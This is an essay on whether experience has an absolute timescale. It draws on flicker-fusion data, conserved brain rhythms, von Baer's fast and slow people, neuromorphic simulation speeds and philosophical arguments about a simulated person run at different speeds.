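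### Flicker in birds, flies and people

A light that flickers fast enough looks steady. The flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which this begins, is one of the few measures of timing that researchers can compare across many species. Mogensen gives about 60 Hz for humans and 146 Hz for the pied flycatcher, a small bird that catches insects in the air. Honeybees, dragonflies and flies reach 200 to 350 Hz. One cycle lasts about 17 ms at the human limit, 7 ms at the flycatcher's, and 3 to 5 ms for those insects.

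Kevin Healy and colleagues compared flicker fusion frequencies in a wide range of vertebrates in 2013. Smaller animals and those with higher metabolic rates tended to have higher frequencies, after the analysis accounted for similarities between closely related species. Small animals can turn and accelerate faster, so they have more use for up-to-date information. *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* describes the same idea in terms of manoeuvrability, which usually falls as body mass rises. Fast vision also takes energy, which may explain the link with metabolism.

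The flicker fusion rate measures one limit of one sense. It rises with brightness, and for some species the figure comes from the eye's electrical response, not from a test of what the animal can see. Even in humans it is a poor guide to how fast vision works in general. Eagleman and colleagues describe a display in which a patch alternates between red and green while bars next to it alternate between horizontal and vertical. People can tell which colour goes with which orientation only below about six stimuli a second. A flycatcher's higher flicker fusion rate doesn't imply that it could do this task, or anything else, 2.4 times as fast as a person.

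In 2020 the research organisation Rethink Priorities combined 13 measures to estimate how fast different animals experience time. It concluded that typical rates differ by at most a factor of about a hundred. Whether flicker fusion belongs in such an estimate depends on what felt duration is.

People differ from one another too. Clinton Haarlem and colleagues reported in 2024 that some people saw a light as steady at about 35 Hz while others still saw it flicker above 60 Hz. Someone with a 35 Hz threshold therefore misses changes that another person can see, apparently without either noticing anything unusual about their vision.

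Brain rhythms also vary between people, and the variation is largely inherited. Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer (2013), in *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing*, cite evidence that the pattern of alpha and faster rhythms during sleep is stable enough in adults to identify a person with up to 90% accuracy. Across all frequencies, the correlation between identical twins is close to 0.9. In mice, a single gene seems to account for more than 80% of the variation between strains in theta frequency during REM sleep.

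These differences would be hard to explain if consciousness needed an exact duration, since people with alpha at 8 Hz and at 12 Hz are both conscious. They are compatible with consciousness needing a duration within some range, but we can't tell from comparisons within a single species how wide that range might be.

### Why do mammals share the same rhythms?

Most of the evidence so far suggests that timing varies a great deal, but Buzsáki and colleagues found that most brain rhythms have nearly the same frequencies from one mammal species to another, even though brain volume differs by a factor of 17,000. The shapes of the waves, how long they last, and the behaviour that accompanies them are also nearly the same.

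A big brain needs special wiring to achieve this. Suppose the two halves of a mouse's brain have to fire in step during the gamma rhythm, at about 40 Hz. The areas involved are 5 to 10 mm apart, and a signal travelling at 5 metres a second covers 10 mm in 2 ms. In a human the distance is 70 to 140 mm. At the same speed, a signal would take 28 ms to cover 140 mm, longer than the 25 ms of one cycle. It would have to travel at 70 metres a second to arrive in 2 ms, as in the mouse.

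Thicker fibres carry signals faster, as do fibres with a fatty coating called myelin. But if every fibre in the human brain had thickened in proportion to brain size, the brain would be enormous. Evolution seems to have thickened only a few. Most of the fibres that link the two halves of the human brain are less than 0.8 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, while the thickest 0.1% can exceed 10 micrometres. Across species, the thickest fibres increase most with brain size, which keeps the fastest crossing times between the two halves within a few-fold range.

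Even so, the wiring takes up a lot of room. White matter, which is mostly coated fibres, makes up 6% of the volume of a hedgehog's neocortex and over 40% of a human's. Slow waves during sleep also travel faster in large brains, at 1.2 to 7 metres a second in humans compared with 0.02 to 0.1 in rats, so corresponding areas become active at similar times in both species.

An absolutist could see this as evidence that consciousness has an absolute timescale. Mammals have kept their brain rhythms the same for tens of millions of years, which has taken a great deal of brain tissue. Perhaps they had to, because experience depends on rhythms of roughly these frequencies.

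Buzsáki and colleagues argue that brain rhythms stay the same across species because the brain needs them to. They point out that other rhythms in mammals vary to suit the animal's needs. Nerve circuits drive breathing, for example, yet large aquatic mammals may breathe once every two minutes and mice a hundred times a minute. *The brain timewise* adds that heart rate also falls as animals get bigger. If alpha or gamma had no reason to stay the same, one would expect it to slow down in bigger animals too.

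But the needs they describe have nothing to do with consciousness in particular. Synapses grow stronger when one cell fires within a short period before another, so signals must arrive within that period however far they have travelled. Membrane time constants are also similar across mammals, so a cell in a whale has about as long to combine its inputs as a cell in a shrew. The brain also has to control muscles, and the proteins that make muscles contract work at similar speeds across mammals. *The brain and its time* mentions another shared constraint, which is that different species respond to partly the same environment.

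Sleep rhythms are a good reason to prefer these explanations. Sleep spindles, bursts of activity at about 10 to 18 Hz, occur mostly in sleep without vivid dreams, and their frequency is among the best preserved of any brain rhythm across species. Ripples in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, also occur during sleep and slow only moderately, from 160 to 180 Hz in mice to about 110 Hz in humans. If evolution preserves rhythms this well even when there may be little or no experience, then a rhythm's preservation alone can't show that experience needs it.

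An absolutist might answer that spindles are preserved for memory and gamma for consciousness. This is possible, but it would need separate evidence that consciousness requires gamma near 40 Hz, because the comparison between species provides none.

Theta is the clearest exception to the pattern. According to Buzsáki and colleagues, the hippocampal theta rhythm runs at 6 to 10 Hz in rodents, 4 to 6 Hz in carnivores and 1 to 4 Hz in humans. They suggest that the hippocampus is a single large module, so its signals travel further in species where it is larger, and that it lacks the shortcuts found in the rest of the cortex. *A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation* likewise interprets a rhythm of about 2 Hz in humans as a slower version of the same kind of coordination. If that is right, at least one important rhythm has slowed several-fold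 without losing its function.

Integration windows may be less well preserved across species than rhythms are. *Evidence for evolutionary divergence in temporal integration windows* (2026) reviews recordings from auditory cortex and argues that the windows differ between humans and monkeys.

How the rhythms fit together may matter more than their frequencies. Buzsáki and colleagues note that the rhythms' average frequencies are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each rhythm is faster than the next slower one by roughly the same factor. Slow rhythms also control the strength of faster ones. A burst of gamma, for example, tends to come at a particular point in a theta cycle. If every rhythm ran ten times faster, the factor between neighbours wouldn't change, and each burst would still come at the same point in the slower cycle. So even if consciousness did require these rhythms, it might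 require only the ratios between them.

Mammals are a poor test of these two possibilities because most of them keep their bodies within a few degrees of 37 °C, which gives their cells similar chemical speeds. Animals whose body temperature follows their surroundings, such as lizards, would be more informative. A lizard might be active at 20 °C in the morning and 35 °C in the afternoon. With a Q10 of 2, processes in its brain would run about 2.8 times as fast in the afternoon. If lizards are conscious at both temperatures, which is disputed, then they can have experiences even when the underlying processes take nearly three times as long.

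## Would experience change if the whole brain ran faster or slower?

Warming a lizard speeds up some processes in its brain more than others, so even a lizard wouldn't isolate the effect of speed. In a lecture published in 1864, the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer imagined people whose whole lives ran faster or slower than ours. He estimated that becoming aware of a sensory impression takes between a tenth and a sixth of a second, which allows six to ten impressions a second. He thought people measure everything in nature against this unit, and asked how nature would look to someone with a different one.

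Von Baer first imagined human life shortened to a thousandth of its length. Someone who would have lived for 80 years would die of old age at 29 days, but their pulse would be a thousand times as fast, with just as many impressions between heartbeats. This person could watch a bullet fly past. If born at new moon, they would see the moon fill out and shrink again, and conclude in old age that it had gone for good. They would know of snow only from old writings and find it hard to believe in. Von Baer then shortened life by another factor of a thousand, to about 40 minutes. A philosopher with this lifespan, born on a summer evening, would watch the sun sink and warn his grandchildren that the world was about to freeze.

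People who lived a thousand times more slowly than we do would reach the age of 80,000, and a year would seem to them to last under nine hours. They could see plants grow. In summer, a minute of daylight would alternate with half a minute of darkness, and the sun would appear to trail light behind it. If their lives slowed by another factor of a thousand, they would have only 189 impressions a year and would see the sun as a glowing arc, just as we see a streak when someone waves a burning coal.

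James retold this in *The Principles of Psychology* in 1890, with a person who notices 10,000 events a second instead of ten. He wrote that winters and summers would seem like quarters of an hour to someone a thousand times slower than normal. This must be a slip, since three months would seem to last about two hours at that rate. He thought it rash to deny that some animals might live at such different rates, if not for such long lives.

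James also had a theory of why the present would feel equally long at different speeds. He thought each sensation leaves a trace of brain activity that gradually fades, and that the felt length of the present depends on how much these traces overlap. If you noticed ten stages in a process where you used to notice one, and the traces faded ten times as fast, your present would feel as long as before and contain as many events, but cover only a tenth as much clock time. James suspected hashish does something like this. If the traces faded faster but you noticed no more stages, your present would seem to shrink, as he said his own did when he was exhausted.

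Von Baer stipulated that people with shorter lives would lose nothing of their inner life. The absolute and relative views differ on whether that stipulation is justified.

### The same states at another speed

Suppose that *x* is a long list of numbers describing everything relevant about a brain at one moment, such as the voltage of every cell and the strength of every synapse. If the brain receives no input and has no random noise, its current state determines how it changes:

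d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*)

To speed up every process by a factor of *k*, we multiply the right-hand side by *k*:

d*x*/d*t* = *k* *f*(*x*)

If the original brain's history is *x*(*t*), and both brains start in the same state, the faster brain's history is *y*(*t*) = *x*(*kt*). Differentiating *y*(*t*) gives d*y*/d*t* = *k* *f*(*x*(*kt*)) = *k* *f*(*y*), which is the equation for the faster brain. So the faster brain passes through the same states in the same order, but states that were 30 ms apart are now 30/*k* ms apart.

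| | Human brain | *k* = 1,000 | *k* = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order threshold | 30 ms | 30 microseconds | 30 seconds |
| One alpha cycle | 100 ms | 0.1 ms | 100 seconds |
| Window in the line experiments | 450 ms | 0.45 ms | 7.5 minutes |
| A long estimate of the experienced present | 3 seconds | 3 ms | 50 minutes |

The present in the last row is 100 times as long as the order threshold at every speed. The overlap that James described doesn't change either. If traces take 3 seconds to fade and a new impression arrives every 100 ms, 30 traces are active at once. At *k* = 1,000, traces fade in 3 ms and impressions arrive every 0.1 ms, so there are still 30.

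Real brains are noisy, which complicates the calculation slightly. The faster brain finishes a given piece of processing sooner, so noise has less time to disturb it. To keep the disturbance the same, the variance that the noise adds per second must also rise by a factor of *k*. Any sequence of states is then as likely in one brain as in the other, although the two brains won't pass through identical states. The simulations of Simone's life don't have this problem, because every run carries out the same computations on the same recordings.

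### The argument for the relative view

This calculation gives the relative view its main argument:

1. What a system experiences depends only on its causal organisation, meaning which of its states bring about which others.
2. Speeding up or slowing down every process by the same factor doesn't change the system's causal organisation.
3. So the system has the same experiences at every speed.

The first premise is stronger than it may look. In Simone's case, Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that consciousness is substrate neutral, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the system is made of, and cites David Chalmers's 1996 book *The Conscious Mind* for this idea. Someone could accept that silicon would work as well as nerve cells and still insist that it must run at about the same speed. The relative view requires that speed not matter either.

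The argument also depends on what counts as causal organisation. If it includes how many milliseconds each cause takes to produce its effect, the second premise is false. If it doesn't, anyone who accepts the first premise has already given up the absolute view about the existence and character of experience. The argument therefore can't refute an absolutist, but it shows what an absolutist has to deny.

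The best reason to accept the first premise is that clock time seems to make no difference to anything inside the brain. In a cell with a membrane time constant of 20 ms, 78% of one input's effect is left when a second input arrives 5 ms later. In a brain running a thousand times faster, the time constant is 20 microseconds, the second input arrives after 5 microseconds, and 78% is still left. The cell therefore fires in both brains or in neither. If experience differs between the two brains, there is no matching difference in which cells fire, in what order, or with what effect on other cells. Absolutists can accept this, and some think a description of the mind is incomplete if it leaves out real time, but they need to explain why clock time would matter to experience when it matters to nothing else in the brain.

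Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a fast run contains as much experience as a slow one.

### Could the person tell?

Imagine that Simone's simulation receives no signals from outside. Could she work out how fast it was running?

Suppose she tries to time a thought using a pacemaker in her brain that produces ten pulses a second. If the thought takes three seconds, she counts 30 pulses. At *k* = 1,000 the pacemaker produces 10,000 pulses a second and the thought takes 3 ms, so she counts 30 again. She judges that the thought took three seconds in both cases.

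She can't use memory to tell the runs apart, because her memories are part of her brain's state, and her brain passes through the same states at every speed. What she says or writes about her experience is also the same at every speed. If she says at some point in the slow run that time is dragging, she says it at the corresponding point in the fast run.

She couldn't even detect a change of speed partway through her life, such as if the engineers ran the first half at normal speed and the second half a thousand times faster. She might compare a recent thought with one from childhood, but she would remember something like the earlier thought's pulse count, not its length on the engineers' clock. If they stopped the computer for a year mid-sentence, she would finish the sentence without noticing the pause.

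Mogensen points out that whether two runs are indistinguishable to the subject depends on which moments we compare. After ten minutes by the clock, Simone has lived almost a week in the run at *k* = 1,000 but only ten minutes in the run at normal speed, so her experiences at that moment are quite different. The runs match only if we compare the same stage of her life in each. Mogensen thinks this comparison begs the question about how to measure her welfare. But it is the right comparison for asking whether she could discover *k*, because her evidence at each stage is the same in both runs.

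But her inability to detect *k* doesn't show that *k* makes no difference to her experience. If absolutists are right and experience disappears above some speed, the simulation would still produce every report the real Simone produced, including sincere-sounding descriptions of how things feel. Her reports would be the same whichever view was true, so neither side can use them as evidence.

All of this assumes a clock that doesn't speed up with the brain. If every physical process sped up by the same factor, including the clock that travels with Simone, that clock would show the same durations as before. The absolute and relative views disagree only about cases where the brain's speed changes relative to such a clock.

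### A fast brain in an ordinary world

Von Baer's people were not isolated. He changed their speed and left the sun, the moon and the seasons as they are. To include the outside world, we can write the input from the senses as *u*(*t*):

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*(*t*))

For the faster brain to pass through the same states as before, its input must also arrive *k* times as fast, so that the equation becomes

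d*x*/d*t* = *k* *f*(*x*, *u*(*kt*))

If the input stays at its ordinary speed, the brain goes through different states and the person perceives different things.

For example, a lamp that flickers at 60 Hz is at about the human flicker-fusion limit. A brain running at *k* = 1,000 gets through as much activity in one 17 ms cycle of the lamp as ours does in 17 seconds. A person with that brain would see the lamp slowly brighten and dim, with each cycle seeming to take about 17 seconds. The lamp would have to flicker at about 60,000 Hz to look steady to them.

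Hearing would change even more. Von Baer took the highest audible tone to be about 18,000 vibrations a second, and calculated that his faster people would hear it as a very low tone of 18. Ordinary voices would be far too low for them to hear. If they read the speech in a live transcript instead, a three-second sentence would seem to take 50 minutes. But with an order threshold of 30 microseconds, they could tell which of two clicks came first even if the clicks reached their ears only a few hundred microseconds apart.

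The world would also look dark, which von Baer doesn't mention. A visual system that adds up light for only a thousandth of the usual period collects a thousandth as much. In bright sunshine, it would collect about as much light per integration window as ours does in a dim room.

If a person's brain ran a thousand times as fast but their muscles did not, acting would be tedious, because a half-second reach for a cup would seem to take over eight minutes. Speeding up the arm to match would be difficult, since moving it along the same path a thousand times as fast takes a million times the force. At *k* = 1/1,000, a reaction that normally takes a quarter of a second would take more than four minutes, by which time whatever prompted it would usually be gone.

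Changing the speed of a brain in an ordinary world changes what the person experiences, but both views predict this, because the ratio between the speed of the brain and the speed of its input has changed. The person still doesn't learn *k*, only how their pace compares with that of events around them. Mogensen makes a similar point about time seeming to slow down. If everything slowed down, we would slow down too and presumably wouldn't notice, whereas a mismatch between our speed and the speed of outside events could well make time seem to pass slowly.

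To isolate the effect of speed, we would also have to speed up or slow down the person's surroundings, for instance by simulating a room, a body and a brain together and running all three at the same speed.

### When only part of the brain speeds up

The calculation also fails if some processes inside the brain don't speed up. Suppose every nerve cell becomes ten times faster but signals still take as long as before to travel between cells. In the equation for this brain, the rate of change depends partly on what other cells were doing a time *d* ago:

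d*x*/d*t* = 10 *f*(*x*(*t*), *x*(*t* − *d*))

If we measure time in units ten times shorter, to match the pace of the faster cells, the factor of 10 disappears but the delay becomes 10*d*. This brain is therefore equivalent to a brain with ordinary cells and delays ten times as long, with the whole brain then sped up tenfold.

If the brain's cells ran ten times faster but signals still took as long to travel between them, the delays would disrupt a lot of processing. The fastest fibres carry a signal between the two halves of the human brain in about 2 ms, which is 8% of a 25 ms gamma cycle. With the cells' rhythm sped up tenfold, the cycle would last 2.5 ms and the same delay would take up 80% of it. Cells that used to fire almost together would fire well out of step, unless the rhythm itself changed.

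The delay can also change what kind of behaviour a circuit produces. Take a simple circuit that corrects departures from its normal level of activity, but only after a delay:

d*x*/d*t* = −*g* *x*(*t* − *d*)

Here *x* is the size of the departure and *g* is the strength of the correction. The circuit's behavior depends on the product *gd*, which has no units. If *gd* is below about 0.37, the departure dies away smoothly. If it is above about 1.57, the circuit overcorrects by more each time, so its activity swings back and forth in ever larger swings.

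| | *g* (per ms) | *d* (ms) | *gd* | What the circuit does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | Returns smoothly to normal |
| Only the cells ten times faster | 1 | 2 | 2 | Swings more and more widely |
| Everything ten times faster | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Returns smoothly to normal |

If someone with partly accelerated brain cells became confused or lost consciousness, this wouldn't support the absolute view, because a relativist would expect the same result in a brain with ordinary cells and much longer delays.

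Electronic hardware could easily produce such mismatches. According to figures Mogensen cites, electronic circuits can send signals millions of times faster than nerve cells, but can change state billions of times faster. If an artificial brain used both advantages to the full, its signals would take about a thousand times too long to arrive, relative to the pace of its components. The speed of light also sets a limit. Light is only about four million times faster than a signal in the fastest nerve fibres, so a system as large as a human brain couldn't be sped up by more than that without changing the ratio of signal delays to component pace, though a smaller system could.

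### How fast do brain simulations run?

Engineers already build systems that run models of nerve cells faster or slower than biology. They call such hardware neuromorphic if its design imitates aspects of the nervous system. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) compares how fast different machines run the same model, which represents the roughly 100,000 cells and one billion synapses under less than one square millimetre of cortical surface. The paper reports the time a machine takes divided by the time the model covers, so *k* is one divided by that figure.

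When the model first appeared in 2014, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. If it took five, *k* was 1/300, and a stretch of activity lasting three seconds in the brain would have taken 15 minutes. Machines have since become much faster:

| System | Year of result | Approximate *k* |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker 1, a neuromorphic machine with many small processors | 2018 | 0.05 |
| The same machine with better software | 2019 | 1 |
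| Two linked computers with ordinary processors | 2022 | 1.9 |
| One graphics processor | 2023 | 3.7 |
| A cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips | 2023 | 20 |

SpiNNaker's designers aimed for biological real time, or *k* = 1. BrainScaleS gives each model cell its own analogue circuit, whose voltage changes much as a cell's does but far more quickly. Senk and colleagues put its *k* at 10,000, though only a reduced version of the cortical model fits on it. A newer system, BrainScaleS-2, runs 1,000 times faster than biology, according to *Sustainable operation of research infrastructure for novel computing* (2025). That is von Baer's first factor, and at that speed three seconds of neural activity take 3 ms.

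Larger models run much more slowly. Senk and colleagues describe a simulation of 32 areas of the macaque's visual system as still far from real time, even on modern hardware. They expect that neuromorphic designs could eventually run the small cortical model at *k* = 100, but fixed delays in the hardware make this difficult. A typical simulation advances in steps of 0.1 ms of model time, so at *k* = 100 the machine has one microsecond for each step. An older network connection takes 5 microseconds to pass a message between computers. On graphics processors, one widely used program has to start four separate operations at each step, and each takes at least 2.5 microseconds to start. The total of at least 10 microseconds per step limits *k* to about 10.

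These delays needn't distort the simulated activity the way a slow nerve fibre would distort activity in a fast brain. The program can wait for every signal to arrive before it starts the next step, so a slow connection holds up the whole simulation equally. Some steps may take longer in real time, but durations within the model keep their ratios. Analogue circuits don't wait for one another, so their designers have to match the speed of the connections to the speed of the cells.

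BrainScaleS-2 is also a real example of a fast system in a world that hasn't sped up. In *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (2026), researchers fed it live signals so it could locate a sound from the difference between the sound's arrival times at two ears. A gap of 300 microseconds is tiny for an ordinary nerve cell, but at *k* = 1,000 it is equivalent to 300 ms. The system's speed made it precise enough that the researchers didn't have to stretch out the signals. Senk and colleagues recommend making simulations as fast as possible, except for systems that interact with the real world.

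Simulations on these machines test neural dynamics, not experience. Senk and colleagues require the simulated cells to fire with the right statistics, such as realistic rates and correlations, before they compare two machines' speeds. A simulation can meet this requirement even if it replaces the individual strengths of the synapses between two groups of cells with their average, so meeting it doesn't show that a machine has reproduced a particular brain in detail. The simulated cells are also highly simplified, and few people would expect 100,000 of them to be conscious at any speed. But the results show that engineers can run the same model of neural activity at very different speeds and get matching patterns of firing, which is the part of the relative view's argument that experiments can check.

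## Are there reasons to tie experience to clock time?

Machines that produce the same pattern of firing at different speeds carry out the same computation. If such machines could have experiences, whether those would also be the same depends on whether experience requires something that the computation leaves out, and clock time is an obvious candidate.

### Steps without durations

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described computation using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols, one step at a time, according to fixed rules. The rules determine which step comes next, but not when. The neuroscientist Anil Seth points out in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps without changing the computation.

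A relativist can argue that if the mind is a computation of Turing's kind, and nothing in the computation corresponds to elapsed time, then how long a run takes can't matter to the mind. Mogensen considers this argument for treating all the runs of Simone's life as equally good for her, but rejects it because he thinks it rests on mistaking a well-known limitation of abstract models for a fact about minds. He quotes Timothy van Gelder and Robert Port, who argued in 1995 that an adequate account of thinking must describe "not merely what processes occur but how those processes unfold in time".

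A recipe that said only "mix, bake, cool" would fit both a cake baked for an hour and one baked for a second, but only the first would be edible. Mogensen concludes that we should presume any timeless model of the basis of consciousness to be incomplete. He doesn't rely on the extensional view that an experience must last as long as what it presents.

Defenders of computational theories, including the philosophers Andy Clark and Gualtiero Piccinini, reply that we can add the missing durations to computational models. If a task takes ten operations and the brain needs 40 ms for each, the model predicts that the task takes 400 ms, which an experimenter can check. Van Gelder and Port thought it futile to add time to a timeless kind of model.

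Whoever is right about that, adding durations doesn't single out one speed. In a brain a thousand times faster, each operation would take 40 microseconds and the task 0.4 ms, and those durations would also describe how a process unfolds in time. The cake needs an hour because heat spreads and batter sets at certain rates. If both happened 3,600 times as fast, it would need only a second. Mogensen therefore seems right that the argument from computation fails, but its failure is no reason to think that experience needs 40 ms rather than 40 microseconds.

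### Living processes

Seth also has a positive reason to think that time matters. A computer can wait between steps because its designers separated the program from the hardware, but a living cell has to keep replacing parts that break down, so it can't stop. Seth infers that brain activity depends on continuous physical time in a way that algorithms don't. He adds that experience itself flows and doesn't jump from one state to the next.

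Herzog's group would dispute the claim about flow, since they think conscious perception does change in steps. But even a continuous process can run at different speeds. Seth borrows an example from van Gelder, the governor of a steam engine, in which two heavy balls spin on hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the flow of steam. The governor works continuously and doesn't compute anything. In a simple version, the angle *θ* between the arms and the vertical satisfies

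cos *θ* = *g* / (*L* *ω*²)

where *L* is the length of the arms, *ω* is how fast they spin and *g* is the strength of gravity. If the arms are a quarter as long, the balls reach the same angle when they spin twice as fast. The smaller governor can go through the same movements in half the time. Similarly, the analogue circuits of BrainScaleS-2 change continuously but run a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

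The need for repair also concerns a ratio, that of molecules made to molecules lost. Suppose a cell loses 100 molecules of a protein every hour and makes 100 new ones. If only production slowed to a tenth of its normal rate, the cell would soon run short of the protein, but if the losses slowed equally, it could carry on. Temperature and chemistry keep both rates within narrow limits in human cells, so a living human brain couldn't run a thousand times faster. But Seth allows that living systems not based on carbon might be conscious, and their chemistry might run at a very different pace.

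Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) lists fine-grained timing relations as one of the features of brains that Turing's kind of computation omits. If consciousness depends on these relations, it depends on more than the order of events. But changing the speed of every process by the same factor preserves the ratios between durations, so Seth's suggestion is a problem for the view that only order matters but is compatible with the relative view.

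Seth's main argument applies to digital computation at any speed. He argues that simulating a brain needn't produce consciousness, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. If he is right, Simone's simulation might have no experience even at normal speed, and changing its speed would make no difference. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Continuous change is a clear example, since the governor also changes continuously.

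### Must a mind keep up with its world?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. He concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. In "Fast Thinking", a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett objected that anyone doing this by hand would be far too slow. He argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to act isn't intelligent in any practical sense.

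A branch falling from five metres lands in about a second. A person under it whose brain ran a hundred times slower than ours might need 25 seconds to start moving. But the same person would be safe in a world where branches fell a hundred times more slowly. Dennett's point therefore sets a minimum speed for a mind relative to its surroundings, not a minimum in clock time.

Dennett's argument is also mainly about intelligence. Seth distinguishes intelligence, which is about doing things, from consciousness, which is about what it is like to be something. Dreaming people have experiences even though they respond to very little around them. To apply the argument to experience, we would need a theory in which being conscious partly consists in being able to respond in time. Dennett might have welcomed such a theory, since he explained consciousness in terms of what brains do, but it would still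 allow a slow mind in a slow world to be conscious.

Paul and Patricia Churchland warn against trusting our intuitions about very slow processes in "Could a Machine Think?" (1990), their reply to Searle. They imagine someone who waves a magnet up and down in a dark room to test the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark, so the person concludes the theory is false. But the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, which are too weak and too low in frequency to see. Waving it once a second produces waves at 1 Hz, while visible light has a frequency of about 500 trillion Hz.

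Someone who finds it obvious that Simone would feel nothing if each of her thoughts took a century might be making the same mistake. Searle replied that the comparison fails because electromagnetic waves have physical powers, whereas a program's symbols have none of their own. His objection applies to any program as a basis for minds, whatever its speed.

An absolutist might reply that the magnet must move faster before anyone can see the light. But which frequencies we can see depends on the receptors in our eyes, and the 1 Hz waves exist whether or not anyone can detect them. The luminous room gives us less reason to trust the intuition that slow systems feel nothing, but it gives no positive reason to believe in very slow experience. Physicists had independent evidence that light consists of electromagnetic waves, and nobody has a comparably well-supported theory of consciousness.

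### Could the rate be part of what experience is?

An absolutist can avoid relying on intuitions about slow minds by arguing from the nature of experience:

1. A certain kind of experience is identical with a certain kind of physical process.
2. That kind of process has its rate essentially, so a process with a different rate would be of a different kind.
3. So a process with a different rate would not be that kind of experience.

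The argument is valid, but people who accept the first premise can reject the second. Middle C is a vibration of about 262 Hz, and doubling the frequency turns it into a different note. A melody played at twice the tempo is the same melody. Both the note and the melody are physical processes in the air, so we can't tell whether the rate of experience is essential to it just from knowing that experience is a physical process. We would also need to know which properties of the brain process make it an experience, and absolutists and relativists disagree about that.

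The conclusion also doesn't rule out experience at other speeds. If human pain is a process with a particular rate, a faster process might still be another kind of pain, or some other experience. To show that the faster process wouldn't be an experience at all, an absolutist would have to argue that every experience is identical with a process whose rate falls within a certain range. It would have to be a range, since human brains don't all run at exactly the same speed. The absolutist would then have to explain why experience stops at the ends of that range.

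According to integrated information theory, experience has a definite temporal grain, which is the interval of clock time over which the system's integrated information is greatest. In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) assume for illustration that this interval is about 30 ms. But they expect it to depend on the time constants of cells and synapses, so it should be shorter in a brain where those time constants were shorter.

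### When the process stops

Suppose the engineers pause Simone's simulation for a year halfway through her saying "hello". She can't notice the pause, but her experience might still have a gap. Mogensen notes that an experience of something as uninterrupted might itself be interrupted, so we can't tell from her impression of having said the word in one go whether her experience was interrupted.

The natural answer is that her experience stopped with the computer and resumed when it did. But the stored state might be enough for an experience, in which case she had one unchanging experience for a year. A theory that ties experience to a system's current state might allow this. Comolatti and colleagues explain the felt flow of time in terms of a system's current state, although they write about brains, not paused simulations.

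Pauses are awkward for the relative view because they don't rescale all durations uniformly. If each step normally takes a microsecond and one takes a year, the steps are still in the same order, but the ratios between their durations have changed enormously. A relativist who thinks the pause makes no difference can say either that only the order of steps matters, or that the relevant durations are those in the simulated brain, where the long step still represents 0.1 ms. But a duration in a simulated brain is a number the program uses, not a stretch of physical time. Someone who thinks experience depends on ratios between physical durations may have to accept that pauses matter.

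Absolutists have a similar problem, because a simulation can be slow in more than one way. Each operation might take a long time, or the computer might do the operations quickly and wait in between. Suppose the simulation advances in steps of 0.1 ms, so 100 ms of Simone's life takes 1,000 steps, and each step takes the computer one microsecond.

| Wait after each step | Time to run 100 ms of Simone's life | *k* | Total time spent computing |
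|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 ms | 100 | 1 ms |
| 99 microseconds | 100 ms | 1 | 1 ms |
| 1 second | about 17 minutes | about 1/10,000 | 1 ms |
| 1 year | about 1,000 years | about 1/300 billion | 1 ms |

If the waits contain no experience, all four runs fit Simone's 100 ms into the same 1 ms of computing. An absolutist who thinks the second run is conscious because it matches the speed of a human brain must count the waits as part of the process, although the computer is idle 99% of the time. An absolutist who excludes the waits must treat all four runs alike, including the one that takes a thousand years.

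If experience needed uninterrupted physical change, continuity would be essential to it, but a particular speed would not. A nerve cell that fires five times a second, with impulses lasting 1 ms, is silent for 99.5% of the time, but its voltage and chemistry keep changing between impulses. In a paused computer, the relevant activity stops. The requirement would rule out the run at normal speed as well as the slow ones, but an analogue machine could meet it at *k* = 1,000.

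### Whose clock?

If experience depends on clock time, we also need to know which clock. Suppose Simone's simulation runs on a spaceship moving at a steady speed *v* relative to the Earth. Under special relativity, the time *τ* that passes on the ship's clock is related to the time *t* between the same events in the Earth's frame by

*τ* = *t* √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. At 80% of the speed of light, the square root is 0.6, so a process that takes 30 ms by the ship's clock takes 50 ms as measured from the Earth. At 99.995% of the speed of light, it takes about 3 seconds.

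Suppose experience requires this process to take less than 40 ms. At 80% of the speed of light, Simone would be conscious according to measurements made on the ship but not those made from Earth. People on Earth, in turn, would not be conscious according to measurements made from the ship, because each group measures the other's processes as slow. But whether someone is conscious surely can't depend on who is measuring.

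The solution is to use the subject's proper time, which is the time shown by a clock that travels with her. All observers agree on that clock's reading. Simone's process takes 30 ms of proper time however fast the ship is moving. So an absolute duration, in this debate, doesn't need the single universal time that Newton believed in.

Travelling close to the speed of light therefore doesn't test the absolute view. The ship's clock and Simone's simulation keep their usual pace relative to each other, so *k* doesn't change. If an astronaut travels to a star and back at 80% of the speed of light, and the trip takes ten years by Earth's clocks, she ages six years. Both views are consistent with her having had six years of experience.

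One clock is accurate enough for a human brain, since the brain's parts travel together and light crosses it in about half a nanosecond. A simulation that ran partly on the Earth and partly on the spaceship would have no single proper time, so an absolutist would need a further rule to say how long its experiences lasted.

### What would count as evidence?

If a subject and her surroundings all sped up or slowed down by the same factor, she would give the same reports as before, so her reports can't show whether experience has an absolute timescale.

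Relativists might adapt a thought experiment that Seth discusses, in which surgeons replace a person's brain cells one by one with silicon parts that do exactly the same job. The person behaves as before throughout, and it seems strange to suppose that their consciousness fades without affecting what they say. Engineers could speed up Simone's simulation just as gradually. If they raised its speed by 1% at a time, it would run a thousand times faster after about 700 steps, and no single step seems likely to remove her experience.

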